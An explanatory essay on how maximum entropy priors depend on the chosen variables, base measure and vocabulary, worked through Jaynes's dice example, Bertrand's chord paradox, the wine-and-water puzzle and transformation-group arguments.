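# How maximum entropy priors depend on the choice of variables and description language

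## What is a maximum entropy prior?

A maximum entropy prior is the most spread-out probability distribution that fits the facts known before looking at the evidence. Entropy is the usual measure of spread. Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs developed the mathematics in the late nineteenth century to study the physics of gases, and the physicist Edwin Jaynes turned it into a general rule of inference in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). The distributions this rule produces now underpin much of data analysis and machine learning, as Strimmer (2026) notes in *From Physics to Statistics*. But "spread out" has no meaning until someone decides what the possibilities are and how much each of them counts, and two people with the same facts can decide differently.

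### Degrees of belief, priors and indifference

Probability here means a degree of belief, not a long-run frequency. According to *Honesty in Inference*, an American Scientist review of Jaynes's book on probability, Jaynes revived Pierre-Simon Laplace's view that a probability is the degree of belief warranted by a given body of information. It can change when the information changes, even if the thing itself does not. A coin under someone's hand already shows heads or tails, but 1/2 is still a sensible probability for a person who has not looked.

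The prior is the distribution a person holds before taking the evidence at hand into account. Bayes' rule turns it into a new distribution, the posterior:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a drawer holds one fair coin and one coin with heads on both sides, and someone picks one without looking, tosses it and gets heads. The prior probability that it was the two-headed coin is 1/2, and the posterior is 2/3. If the drawer had held 99 fair coins and one two-headed coin, the prior would be 1/100 and the same toss would give a posterior of about 0.02. Bayes' rule computes the posterior from the prior and the evidence, but it doesn't determine the prior.

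The oldest general rule for choosing priors is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Laplace applied it even to an unknown chance of success. Jaynes (1968) quotes him in *Prior Probabilities* as writing that "we may suppose all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely". With this prior, after r successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (r + 1)/(n + 2). Jaynes illustrates a problem with this formula using an unlabelled jar in a chemical laboratory. If one small sample dissolves in water, any chemist concludes that the rest will too, but Laplace's formula gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve.

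The principle of indifference also provides no way to use partial information. If a die has been landing mostly on high numbers, equal probabilities for its six faces contradict the evidence, and the principle does not supply a replacement. Maximum entropy is meant to provide a way to choose probabilities that fit such evidence.

### Entropy

The engineer Claude Shannon introduced entropy into the theory of communication in 1948. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ it is

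H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The quantity log(1/pᵢ) is large when outcome i would be surprising, so H is the average surprise. If one outcome is certain, H is zero. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33.

For n possibilities with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy H is largest when they are all equally probable. The proof uses the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1. If we set x = 1/(n pᵢ), multiply both sides by pᵢ and sum over all i, the left side becomes H − log n and the right side becomes 1 − 1 = 0. So H is at most log n, and it reaches log n only when every pᵢ equals 1/n.

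Shannon showed that this formula is the only one, up to the choice of units, that meets a few simple requirements. One of them, which is important later, is that the uncertainty about which group an outcome belongs to, plus the uncertainty about which member of that group it is (averaged over the groups), must equal the total uncertainty about the outcome.

### Jaynes's rule and its exponential form

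The maximum entropy principle is to adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the known constraints. The constraints usually fix averages. If some function f of the outcome has a known average F, one maximises the entropy H subject to Σ pᵢ = 1 and Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) = F.

The standard tool is the Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown that attaches each constraint to the quantity one wants to maximise:

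−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − F)

Differentiating with respect to pᵢ and setting the result to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 + α + λ f(xᵢ) = 0. Solving for pᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(λ f(xᵢ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λ f(xⱼ))

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and the known average F determines λ. Because entropy is a concave function, this solution is the maximum. Each further constraint adds a term (λ₂f₂, λ₃f₃ and so on) inside the exponential. If the only constraint is Σ pᵢ = 1, every pᵢ is the same, so the principle of indifference is a special case. Physicists call the general formula the Boltzmann distribution, and statisticians call it an exponential family.

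The standard illustration comes from lectures that Jaynes gave at Brandeis University in 1962. In the version that Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces, somebody has thrown a die N times and reports only that the average number of spots was 4.5, where an honest die should average about 3.5. What probability should each face have on the next throw? Here f is just the number of spots, so each face is more probable than the one below it by the same factor. An average of 4.5 requires a factor of about 1.449, or λ ≈ 0.371:

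| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

The maximum entropy distribution for a die that averages 4.5 has an entropy of 1.61 nats, compared with 1.79 for a fair die. Many other distributions also average 4.5, such as one where the die shows only fours and fives, equally often. That distribution has an entropy of just 0.69, and choosing it would rule out the other four faces without evidence.

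These six probabilities can serve as a prior. If a witness reports that the next throw came up even, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a six from 0.347 to 0.587. Jaynes used the same procedure on a problem in crystal physics. Scattering experiments had determined one average over the sites that an impurity atom might occupy. Jaynes used maximum entropy to turn that average into a prior over sites, which Bayes' rule could then update with data on how neutrons bounced off the crystal.

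### Why people want such a rule

Part of the appeal of a maximum entropy prior is that it is, in Jaynes's words, "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any distribution with lower entropy favours some outcomes more than the constraints require, so anyone who adopts it needs a reason for doing so. Redundant information also leaves the prior unchanged, because a new constraint that only repeats what the distribution already implied has a multiplier of zero.

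Jaynes also wanted people with the same prior information to assign the same prior probabilities, and he took this as the basic requirement on any theory of priors. Personalist statisticians such as Leonard Savage rejected the requirement and let reasonable people start from different priors, an approach Jaynes thought belonged to psychology. But the maximum entropy rule can meet this aim only for what Jaynes called testable information, meaning information that any proposed distribution either clearly satisfies or clearly violates. For example, an average of 4.5 is testable information, but a report that Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100 is not.

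Jaynes also had a counting argument, which goes back to Boltzmann. If the die is thrown M times, the number of possible sequences of results that share a given set of frequencies grows roughly as exp(M × H), where H is the entropy of those frequencies. Among the frequencies that satisfy the constraints, the maximum entropy ones therefore correspond to by far the most sequences. With 1,000 throws, frequencies whose entropy is 0.01 below the maximum correspond to about 22,000 times fewer sequences. The predicted frequencies are overwhelmingly likely only if the constraints include everything that influences the die, so Jaynes did not take this argument as proof that they will appear.

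Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, accepts the counting argument but rejects maximum entropy as a general rule. On this view, maximum entropy works in physics as a shortcut for an exact calculation. In that calculation, very large samples are drawn from a uniform distribution, those without the required averages are discarded, and almost all the rest look like the maximum entropy distribution. This does not justify the shortcut when there is no reason to think the underlying distribution is uniform. Shalizi also objects to treating an observed average as an expected value. The report on the die gives the average of N past throws, but the calculation fixes the expected value of the next one, and nothing in logic or probability theory makes the two equal. The step looks reasonable enough for large N, but not for N = 2.

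### The base measure

The counting argument assumes a uniform distribution, because it treats every sequence of throws as equally likely. Strimmer drops that assumption and shows that if the faces start with unequal probabilities, the same calculation gives an entropy relative to those starting probabilities. Ordinary entropy is the case in which the starting probabilities are all equal, so it too depends on a weighting of the possibilities, called the base measure.

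A maximum entropy prior depends on how the possible outcomes are described. This is easy to overlook with a short list of outcomes, because counting each one once doesn't feel like a choice. It is easier to see with a continuous variable. The obvious analogue of Shannon's formula is then the differential entropy, −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx, where p(x) is a probability density. Switching from metres to centimetres adds the same constant to the entropy of every distribution, so the same distribution still has the highest entropy. But switching to a variable that stretches some regions more than others changes which distribution that is.

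A particle moves along a line with a known average kinetic energy. Maximising the differential entropy over its velocity gives a normal distribution, under which the energy has about a 25 per cent probability of being below a tenth of its average. Maximising over the energy instead gives an exponential distribution, and that probability becomes about 9.5 per cent. The average energy alone does not determine which variable to use, but a physicist has a reason to favour velocity, because the laws of motion preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta.

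Jaynes held that differential entropy was simply the wrong formula, since Shannon's theorem covers only discrete lists and nobody had derived the continuous version. If one starts from a discrete list and packs the points ever more densely, the limit (after removing a term that grows without bound) is

−∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points. This is the base measure in continuous form. Without the minus sign, and with m scaled so that it integrates to one, the expression is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of p from m. It measures how far p departs from m, it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two coincide. A change of variable multiplies p and m by the same factor, so their ratio stays put and the value does not change. Maximising entropy against a base measure therefore means staying as close to m as the constraints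 permit, and the solution is the earlier exponential multiplied by m(x).

That fixes the formula, but m still has to be chosen. Without constraints, the solution is m itself, up to scale. Jaynes recognized that m is therefore the prior for complete ignorance, and that finding it is the old difficulty that "has always plagued Bayesian statistics". Jaynes proposed looking for m in the symmetries of a problem. Leaving m out of the formula does not avoid the choice, because writing entropy in the standard form implicitly fixes a base measure, as *Relative entropy, Haar measures and relativistic canonical velocity distributions* points out.

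The rule therefore takes the list of possibilities, the base measure and the constraints as given. *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through* (Grünwald, 2013) includes all three in the formal definition. They are not always clearly distinct. Jaynes describes the failures of classical physics around 1900 as the result of a missing constraint, that energy comes in discrete levels, but they could equally be described as the result of a wrong list of possibilities.

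### Splitting cases, changing variables, changing vocabulary

The simplest way to alter the inputs is to split a case in two. Grünwald imagines one person who distinguishes outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and another who can only tell outcome 1 from the rest. With no constraints, the first gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/3 and the second gives it 1/2. The difference follows from Shannon's grouping requirement. If outcomes 2 and 3 are equally likely, the entropy over three outcomes equals the entropy over the two groups plus log 2 times the probability of the group "2 or 3". This extra term raises the probability of the larger group, and the second person's calculation omits it. Giving "2 or 3" a base weight of 2 brings the answer back to 1/3, so splitting a case and reweighting it have the same effect. This is a difficulty for Jaynes's hope, in 1968, that maximum entropy might be the final solution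 for discrete priors. Grünwald thinks such disagreements matter only when no list of cases or weighting is natural. For a die, physical symmetry makes the six faces the natural list.

A change of continuous variable, such as from velocity to energy, keeps the same possibilities but changes which intervals count as equal. The best-known puzzles about this are called Bertrand's paradox. *Of dice and men. Subjective priors, gauge invariance, and nonequilibrium thermodynamics* (2013) shows that a suitable change of coordinates can achieve any change of prior. For a single variable with a smooth, positive density, relabeling each value by the probability of falling below it makes the density flat. Choosing a flat prior therefore rules out almost nothing unless the variable is also specified.

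The basic vocabulary can also change, whether it is the set of features used to describe the world or the programming language used to write hypotheses. Renaming a finite list one for one does not change its maximum entropy distribution. But a vocabulary with more colour words divides the same objects into more cases, and so changes the uniform prior. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, trace maximum entropy's sensitivity to such changes directly to the same problem in the uniform prior. The choice of programming language affects the base measure under a common proposal, which weights each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that expresses it and halves the weight for every extra bit. A hypothesis that takes 10 bits in one language and 15 in another then gets 32 times the weight in the first, before normalisation and before any evidence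 is considered.

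## How can two descriptions of the same ignorance give different probabilities?

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, consider how probable it is that an object is colourful when nobody has any information about it. If the vocabulary contains only the proposition *colourful*, there are two possible states, and maximum entropy gives each a probability of 1/2. If the vocabulary instead contains *red*, *blue* and *green*, each of which can be true or false, there are eight states. "Colourful" now means that at least one of the three propositions is true, which holds in every state except the one where all three are false. Maximum entropy gives each state a probability of 1/8, so the probability that the object is colourful rises to 7/8.

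Those eight states include objects that are red and green at once. If the colours exclude one another, only four states remain (red, blue, green and colourless) and the probability falls from 7/8 to 3/4. That drop reflects a fact about colours, whereas the further drop to 1/2 reflects only the number of words. With ten words for exclusive colours, the probability would be 10/11.

Halpern and Koller's other example includes some information, that half of all birds fly, and concerns the probability that an unknown thing is a bird. The propositions *bird* and *fly* give four states: flying birds, flightless birds, flying things that are not birds, and flightless things that are not birds. The information requires only that the two kinds of bird be equally probable. Equal probabilities for all four states satisfy that, so the probability of a bird is 1/2. The propositions *bird* and *flying bird*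 give only three states, because a flying bird has to be a bird. Equal probabilities satisfy the constraint again, but now the probability of a bird is 2/3. Everything that isn't a bird falls into one state, because a bat and a stone can't be distinguished in the second vocabulary.

### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. He gave three answers, each of which seems to follow from the principle of indifference.

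If the circle has radius 1, the side of the triangle is √3. A chord at distance r from the centre has length 2√(1 − r²), so it is longer than the side exactly when r is less than 1/2.

If the ends of the chord are equally likely to fall anywhere on the circumference, the probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3. We can turn the triangle so that one of its corners sits at one end of the chord. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner.

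Suppose instead that the distance r is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Half of these values are below 1/2, so the probability is 1/2.

Or suppose that the midpoint of the chord is equally likely to fall anywhere inside the circle. A long chord has its midpoint within a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which covers a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, describes these answers as uniform densities over three different variables. They can all be written in terms of r, because the direction of a chord has no effect on its length. What differs is the function of r that each calculation spreads evenly, and it is easy to add more, such as the length of the chord itself:

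| Variable spread evenly | Resulting density of r | Probability of a long chord |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the radii to the two ends | 2 / (π√(1 − r²)) | 1/3 |
| Distance from the centre, r | 1 | 1/2 |
| Area of the disc closer to the centre than the midpoint, as a share of the whole (r²) | 2r | 1/4 |
| Length of the chord | r / √(1 − r²) | 0.134 |

*Liouville Supplemental* (2022) makes the same comparison on the disc of midpoints. Spreading the distance evenly crowds the midpoints towards the centre, and spreading the ends evenly crowds them towards both the centre and the rim, so neither distribution is uniform by area.

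More than four answers are possible. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), indifference here requires only that rotating the circle leave the distribution of chords unchanged. Every distribution in the table meets that requirement, and for any number from 0 to 1, some distribution meets it and makes that number the probability of a long chord.

### Wine and water

Bertrand's question does not say how the chord is drawn, but the same trouble arises when nothing is drawn. In a puzzle that the mathematician Richard von Mises described in 1928, a glass contains a mixture of wine and water, with at least a third as much wine as water and at most three times as much. What is the probability that there is at most twice as much wine as water?

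Let x be the amount of wine divided by the amount of water. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 3, then

P(x ≤ 2) = (2 − 1/3) / (3 − 1/3) = 5/8

But the amount of water divided by the amount of wine, y = 1/x, also lies between 1/3 and 3, and x is at most 2 exactly when y is at least 1/2. If y is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, then

P(y ≥ 1/2) = (3 − 1/2) / (3 − 1/3) = 15/16

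Spreading probability evenly over x makes it 75% likely that the glass holds more wine than water, but spreading it evenly over y makes this only 25% likely.

### Why the maximum moves

The continuous examples all follow from the rule for changing variables. Let y = g(x), where g is smooth and increasing. A small interval of x with width dx becomes an interval of y with width g′(x) dx. Both intervals describe the same event, so they must have the same probability. If p is the density of x and q is the density of y, then q(y) × g′(x) dx = p(x) dx, and so

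q(y) = p(x) / g′(x)

For a decreasing function, such as y = 1/x, the same rule holds with the absolute value of g′(x). This factor is how much the new variable stretches the scale near x. A density that is flat in x is flat in y only if the new variable stretches the scale equally everywhere.

Substituting q into the formula for differential entropy gives

h(y) = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/g′(x)] dx = h(x) + ∫ p(x) log g′(x) dx

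The entropy therefore shifts by the expected logarithm of the stretching factor. Unless that factor is constant, as in a change of units, the shift depends on p. Distributions that put more probability where the stretching is strong gain more entropy, so the maximum entropy distribution moves towards those regions. If the range is bounded and there are no other constraints, h(y) is highest when p(x) is proportional to g′(x), which makes the density flat in y.

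Two of Bertrand's calculations illustrate this, with x = r, y = r² and a stretching factor of 2r:

| Distribution | Entropy computed in r | Entropy computed in r² |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in r (long chord: 1/2) | 0 | −0.307 |
| Flat in r² (long chord: 1/4) | −0.193 | 0 |

The reversed order of the entropies is the important result. Their signs have no special meaning, because differential entropy can be negative, unlike Shannon's entropy for a discrete list.

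### When both sides share a constraint

The two calculations can disagree even when we have some real information. Suppose a factory makes square tiles of different sizes, and we know only that their average side is 1 metre. Let x be the side of a tile in metres and y = x² its area.

Maximising entropy over x with an average of 1 gives the exponential density

p(x) = exp(−x)

so the probability that a tile's side is below half a metre is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 0.393.

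Someone who works with areas has the same information, which now says that the average of √y is 1. Jaynes's formula gives a density for y proportional to exp(−λ√y). (The sign of λ is reversed here to keep it positive.) To express this in terms of x, one multiplies by the stretching factor 2x, which gives a density proportional to x exp(−λx). The average of such a density is 2/λ, so λ has to be 2. Making the total probability one then gives

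p(x) = 4x exp(−2x)

The probability of a side below half a metre is now 1 − 2exp(−1), or 0.264. The exponential density is highest at zero, so the smallest tiles are the most common, whereas the other density is zero there and peaks at half a metre. The probability of a side above 3 metres is 5.0% under the exponential density and 1.7% under the other.

Both calculations satisfy the constraint and maximise entropy correctly, but they measure entropy over different variables. The exponential density has the higher entropy over sides (1 against 0.884), while the other density has the higher entropy over areas (1.307 against 1.116).

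Adding constraints usually brings the two distributions closer together without making them equal. Maximising entropy over x gives a density proportional to exp(λf(x)), and maximising it over y gives one proportional to g′(x) exp(λf(x)), with its own value of λ. Further constraints change only the exponential, so the factor g′(x) remains. But if the constraints fix the average of log g′(x), the exponential can absorb that factor. If the factory also reported the average of log x, for example, the two calculations would give the same distribution of tiles.

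### Choosing by entropy, or averaging

We cannot choose the variable by calculating the maximum entropy for each candidate and taking the highest. Even a change of units shifts the entropy, so entropies from different variables are not comparable.

Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, use this difficulty to argue that maximum entropy cannot solve Bertrand's problem. They point out that the set of chords has no measure of its own, so measuring it requires mapping the chords onto something else, such as an interval or a disc. There are infinitely many ways to do this, and entropy has no upper bound across them, so infinitely many distributions tie for first place. If the tied distributions disagree about the probability of a long chord, Bertrand's problem remains unsolved. They could agree only on 1/2, because for any mapping that gives more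 than 1/2 there is another that swaps the long chords with the rest and gives less. But by the same argument, chords shorter than half the triangle's side have probability 1/2, and so do chords between half the side and the full side. These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves none for long chords and contradicts the 1/2 already assigned to them.

This argument doesn't affect someone who settles on one variable in advance. If that variable is r, the flat density on the interval from 0 to 1 is the only one with maximum entropy. But then the answer of 1/2 comes from choosing r, and maximum entropy adds nothing to the principle of indifference. Shackel and Rowbottom also note that Jaynes's attempt on Bertrand's question used symmetry and no entropy calculation.

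Another idea is to average over the descriptions. Bertrand's three answers average 13/36, or about 0.36. Adding the chord's length as a fourth description lowers the average to about 0.30. The average therefore depends on which descriptions are included, much as the probability of *colourful* depended on which colours were in the vocabulary.

A theorem in Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, shows that averaging over all distributions cannot remove this dependence on the choice of variables. If a distribution on an interval stays the same however we cut the interval into equal pieces and shuffle them, it must be flat. But a flat distribution changes when we stretch some parts of the interval and squeeze others. For example, squeezing the left half into the leftmost quarter puts half the probability on a quarter of the length. No distribution can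 therefore stay the same under both shuffling and stretching, and averaging over all distributions cannot produce a notion of equal size that was not there at the start. Sassoli de Bianchi would take that notion from the physical object that produces the chord.

### What turns a difference into an inconsistency

Someone who accepted both answers about the wine and water would be inconsistent. Given a ticket that pays a dollar if there is at most twice as much wine as water, they would buy it for 15/16 of a dollar and sell it for 5/8, losing 5/16 whatever the glass contained. But nobody has to accept both answers, so a critic needs to show that the rule supports each of them equally well. This requires that the two descriptions contain the same information and that there be no reason to prefer either variable.

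In the continuous examples, the two descriptions carry the same information, because anyone who knows the side of a tile can work out its area, and vice versa. The colour example is less clear. A person with words for red, blue and green may know that there are several ways to be colourful, while a person with only the word *colourful* may not. Letting that knowledge affect the probability isn't obviously a mistake, so the critic has to assume that both people know about the three colours but only one lists them separately.

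Halpern and Koller try to separate vocabulary from knowledge by imagining two agents that have different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, but have not yet observed anything. Both can describe the distance to a tree. If vocabulary alone affected their conclusions, an agent could change its opinion about the distance by switching sensors, without observing anything. Halpern and Koller find this unreasonable, although they accept that a well-chosen vocabulary often carries information about the world.

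Specifying how the chord is chosen gives a reason to prefer one variable in Bertrand's question. The probability is 1/3 if two spins of a pointer mark the chord's ends, and 1/4 if its midpoint is marked by a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere in the circle. These answers don't conflict, because each is correct for a different experiment. Shackel and Rowbottom regard specifying the experiment as an evasion, since Bertrand asked about a random chord in general. In Shackel (2007), *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, the principle should be enough to assign probabilities to possibilities, and such a rule should not need a description of the experiment. *The Principles of Probability* makes a more modest claim, that indifference narrows down the possible distributions but need not single one out, so getting several answers is not a paradox. Jaynes could not use this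 defence, because he wanted people with the same information to arrive at the same prior.

The glass of wine and water is a better case for the critic, because we don't know how the glass was filled and have no reason to put wine rather than water in the numerator. More than one variable treats the two liquids alike, so requiring that symmetry doesn't settle the probability. Spreading the fraction of wine evenly between 1/4 and 3/4 gives a probability of 5/6, while spreading the logarithm of the ratio evenly gives about 0.82.

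## Can symmetry pick out the right variables?

Jaynes thought it could. In 1968 he argued that the principle of indifference fails when people apply it to events, such as equal intervals of a variable, because intuition is a poor guide to which events are equally likely. He proposed applying it to whole problems instead. If a change of viewpoint turns a problem into one that looks exactly the same, someone equally ignorant about both problems should assign the same prior in each. Jaynes called a set of such changes a transformation group, and used it to find the base measure m(x).

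### Location, scale and chance

An instrument measures the position μ of an object on a line, with errors that don't depend on where the object is. One observer has a prior density f(μ). Another measures from a different origin, so that μ′ = μ + b, and has a prior density g(μ′). Both describe the same object, so g(μ + b) = f(μ). This is only the rule for changing variables. But if neither observer knows anything about the position, they face the same problem, so g and f must be the same function:

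f(μ + b) = f(μ) for every b

Only a flat density satisfies this.

For a scale s, such as the typical size of the instrument's errors, the second observer uses a different unit, so s′ = as. The rule for changing variables gives a × g(as) = f(s). If neither observer knows anything about the absolute scale, then again g = f, and

a f(as) = f(s)

Setting s = 1 gives f(a) = f(1)/a, so the density is proportional to 1/s. This density gives the range from 1 to 10 the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, whatever the unit. The statistician Harold Jeffreys had already proposed it for positive quantities, but Jaynes thought the real justification was that s is a scale.

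Jaynes's third example is an unknown chance of success, p. He imagined a large population whose members have read conflicting reports and so hold different opinions about p. Everyone then receives the same new evidence, and Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Jaynes counted the population as completely ignorant if this update leaves the distribution of opinions unchanged. Multiplying the odds by a factor shifts their logarithm by a constant, so the logarithm must have a flat density, as a location does. In terms of p, the density is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)].

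This prior puts far more weight near 0 and 1 than Laplace's flat prior does. After one sample from the unlabelled jar dissolves, the weight is overwhelmingly on chances close to 1, which matches the chemist's answer. After one success and one failure, the distribution becomes flat. Jaynes therefore took Laplace's prior to describe a person who already knows that both results are possible.

None of these densities can be a probability distribution over its full range, because each integrates to infinity. Jaynes replied that complete ignorance is an idealisation, since moving the origin from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula would change any problem on Earth. He meant the densities as base measures, which constraints would turn into usable priors.

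For the tiles with an average side of 1 metre, the side s and the area y are both scales, so symmetry gives them the base measures 1/s and 1/y. These describe the same weighting of tiles, so people who work with sides and people who work with areas now agree. But the maximum entropy density over sides would be proportional to exp(−λs)/s, which has an infinite total because of the weight on very small tiles. There is no answer until someone sets a minimum size, which the factory never reported. With a minimum side of 1 centimetre, the probability of a side below half a metre is 0.66, and with a minimum of 1 millimetre it is 0.73.

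The result can also depend on the exact transformation. When the location μ and scale s are both unknown, Jaynes shifted μ by b and multiplied s by a, which gives a prior proportional to 1/s. But a change from metres to centimetres multiplies μ as well as s. The rule for changing variables then has a factor of a² instead of a, and the same argument gives a prior proportional to 1/s².

### Jaynes's answer to Bertrand

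Bertrand did not specify the circle's size, its position or the direction from which anyone views it. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes argued that if the question has a definite answer, the answer cannot depend on any of these. He imagined tossing long straws onto a circle of radius R. Let r and θ be the distance and direction of a chord's midpoint from the centre, and let f(r, θ) be the midpoint's probability density per unit area.

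The first symmetry is rotation. Observers facing in different directions have the same problem, so f cannot depend on θ.

For changes of scale, Jaynes drew a smaller circle of radius aR around the same centre. Every straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one. If h(r) is the density of midpoints for straws that cross the small circle, then inside that circle

f(r) = h(r) × 2π ∫₀^(aR) f(u) u du

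This is just the formula for conditional probability. Scale symmetry adds that the small problem is a shrunken copy of the large one, so a² h(ar) = f(r). Together the two equations give

a² f(ar) = 2π f(r) ∫₀^(aR) f(u) u du

Differentiating with respect to a and then setting a = 1 gives r f′(r) = (q − 2) f(r), where q is a constant. The solution is

f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q. Bertrand's answer of 1/2 corresponds to q = 1, and his 1/4, from midpoints spread evenly over the disc, corresponds to q = 2. But the density for evenly spread chord endpoints does not have this form. If straws cross one circle at evenly spread points, their crossings of a smaller circle inside it are not evenly spread.

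Translation determines q. If the circle moves a distance b while the straw stays where it is, the midpoint of the new chord is at a distance |r − b cos θ| from the new centre. Any set of straws must have the same probability whichever circle we use to describe it, so

∫ r^(q−1) dr dθ = ∫ |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) dr dθ

for every region of midpoints. This requires q = 1, so

f(r) = 1 / (2πRr)

A thin ring at distance r has circumference 2πr, so the distance itself has a uniform density of 1/R. The probability of a long chord is therefore 1/2.

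Jaynes and Charles Tyler then tested the prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a circle 5 inches across. They sorted 128 successful tosses into ten classes of chord length and found very close agreement. That is enough tosses to distinguish Bertrand's three answers, which predict about 64, 43 and 32 long chords. Jaynes argued that this result should be expected, because any other distribution of straws would produce different chord lengths on circles in different places, and a person who can barely hit the circle doesn't have the skill to arrange that.

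### Which symmetries belong to the problem?

The translation step assumes that the straw stays fixed when the circle moves. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, changes this assumption and gets Bertrand's other answers from the same symmetries. In one version, each straw is attached to a dart, and after the dart lands, the thrower turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of a chord. When the circle moves, the midpoint stays fixed and the chord changes. Translation symmetry then requires f itself to be constant, so q = 2 and the probability is 1/4.

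Drory gets a probability of 1/3 for a long chord by using a spinning needle. The experimenter stands at the centre of the circle, spins the needle, walks to the edge in the direction it indicates, spins again and draws a chord along the second direction. Two angles describe the chord. Changing the size of the circle does not affect them, and the experimenter has to know where the centre is before starting, so neither scale nor translation symmetry restricts their distribution. But the direction the experimenter faces before each spin is arbitrary. If that direction makes no difference, both angles must have flat distributions, which gives 1/3. Drory also describes an experiment with sticks that supports this answer.

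In Drory's view, Jaynes's equations described throwing straws from the start, so the straw test does not confirm an independent calculation. Shackel's complaint about specifying an experiment would then apply to Jaynes too. Jaynes has a partial defence, because a straw's line exists whether or not there is a circle, whereas the needle procedure needs the circle's centre. If a random chord means the part of a random line that falls inside the circle, then 1/2 is the natural answer, though Bertrand's wording does not require that meaning. Henri Poincaré had already found the distribution of lines that stays the same under rotations and translations.

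Jaynes presumed that the question has a definite answer, and recommended doing so partly "as a matter of courtesy" to the person asking. He also recognised that most of what a question omits is no help. For example, Bertrand didn't mention the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, but that omission is useful only to someone who thinks oysters might affect the chords. So a person still has to judge which omissions matter. The method fails if there are too few symmetries to single out one distribution, or so many that no distribution satisfies them all. Jaynes thought the wine and water puzzle had too many, and said that he did not know how to tell in advance which problems his method could solve.

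### Does entropy add anything?

Using relative entropy still requires this judgement, because someone has to choose m first. But relative entropy weakens Shackel and Rowbottom's argument that maximum entropy cannot solve Bertrand's problem. They argue that infinitely many distributions tie for first place because differential entropy has no upper limit across the possible mappings of the chords. With a fixed base measure m that integrates to one, no distribution scores above 0 and only m scores 0, so there is no tie and their paradox about long and short chords does not arise.

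That paradox therefore depends on a formula that Jaynes had rejected in 1968. Shackel and Rowbottom do consider relative entropy, and reply that it needs a starting distribution, which Bertrand's question does not provide. They are right, but this shows that maximum entropy returns whatever base measure someone supplies, not that it contradicts itself about chords. Their fallback argument, which excludes unbounded entropies, does not show a contradiction either. They note that flat distributions over angle and over distance both have maximum entropy, but each is the maximum only relative to its own base measure.

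Jaynes defined m as the limiting density of a discrete list of points, but starting from a finite list of chords does not resolve Bertrand's paradox. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) reconstructs the paradox with finite sets of actual chords, choosing one uniformly at random. If we mark many equally spaced points on the circle and join every pair, about a third of the chords are long. If we instead draw equally spaced parallel chords and repeat this in many directions, about half are long. Both lists become denser as we add chords, but they approach different base measures.

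### Proposals since 2014

In *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi proposed a unique answer for each kind of thrown object. For a stick, they divide the range of positions into n equal cells. There are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to choose one or more cells and spread the probability evenly over them. Averaging the resulting distributions and letting n grow gives a flat distribution and a probability of 1/2. The same method gives 1/3 for two pebbles that mark the ends of a chord and 1/4 for one pebble that marks its midpoint.

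Shackel objected in a later book that an average over distributions needs a second-order distribution to weight them, so the paradox recurs in the choice of that distribution. Sassoli de Bianchi answered in October 2026 with a uniqueness theorem. If swapping cells of equal length leaves the second-order distribution unchanged, every such cell must have the same average probability, so the overall average is flat whatever the other weights are. This stops the regress only if we already know which cells have equal length. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) concludes that the paradox will keep arising whenever people leave the physical description of the thrown object implicit.

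Two proposals from 2023 try to identify the right variable directly. Richard Chechile, in *Bertrand's Paradox Resolution and Its Implications for the Bing–Fisher Problem*, takes the length of the chord as the primary variable, which gives an answer of about 0.13. Length is a reasonable choice because Bertrand asked about it, but he could have picked out exactly the same chords by asking whether the chord passes within half a radius of the centre. That wording would suggest distance from the centre as the variable, and an answer of 1/2. Chechile's distribution also fails Jaynes's test of scale, because lengths spread evenly on one circle are not spread evenly on a smaller circle inside it.

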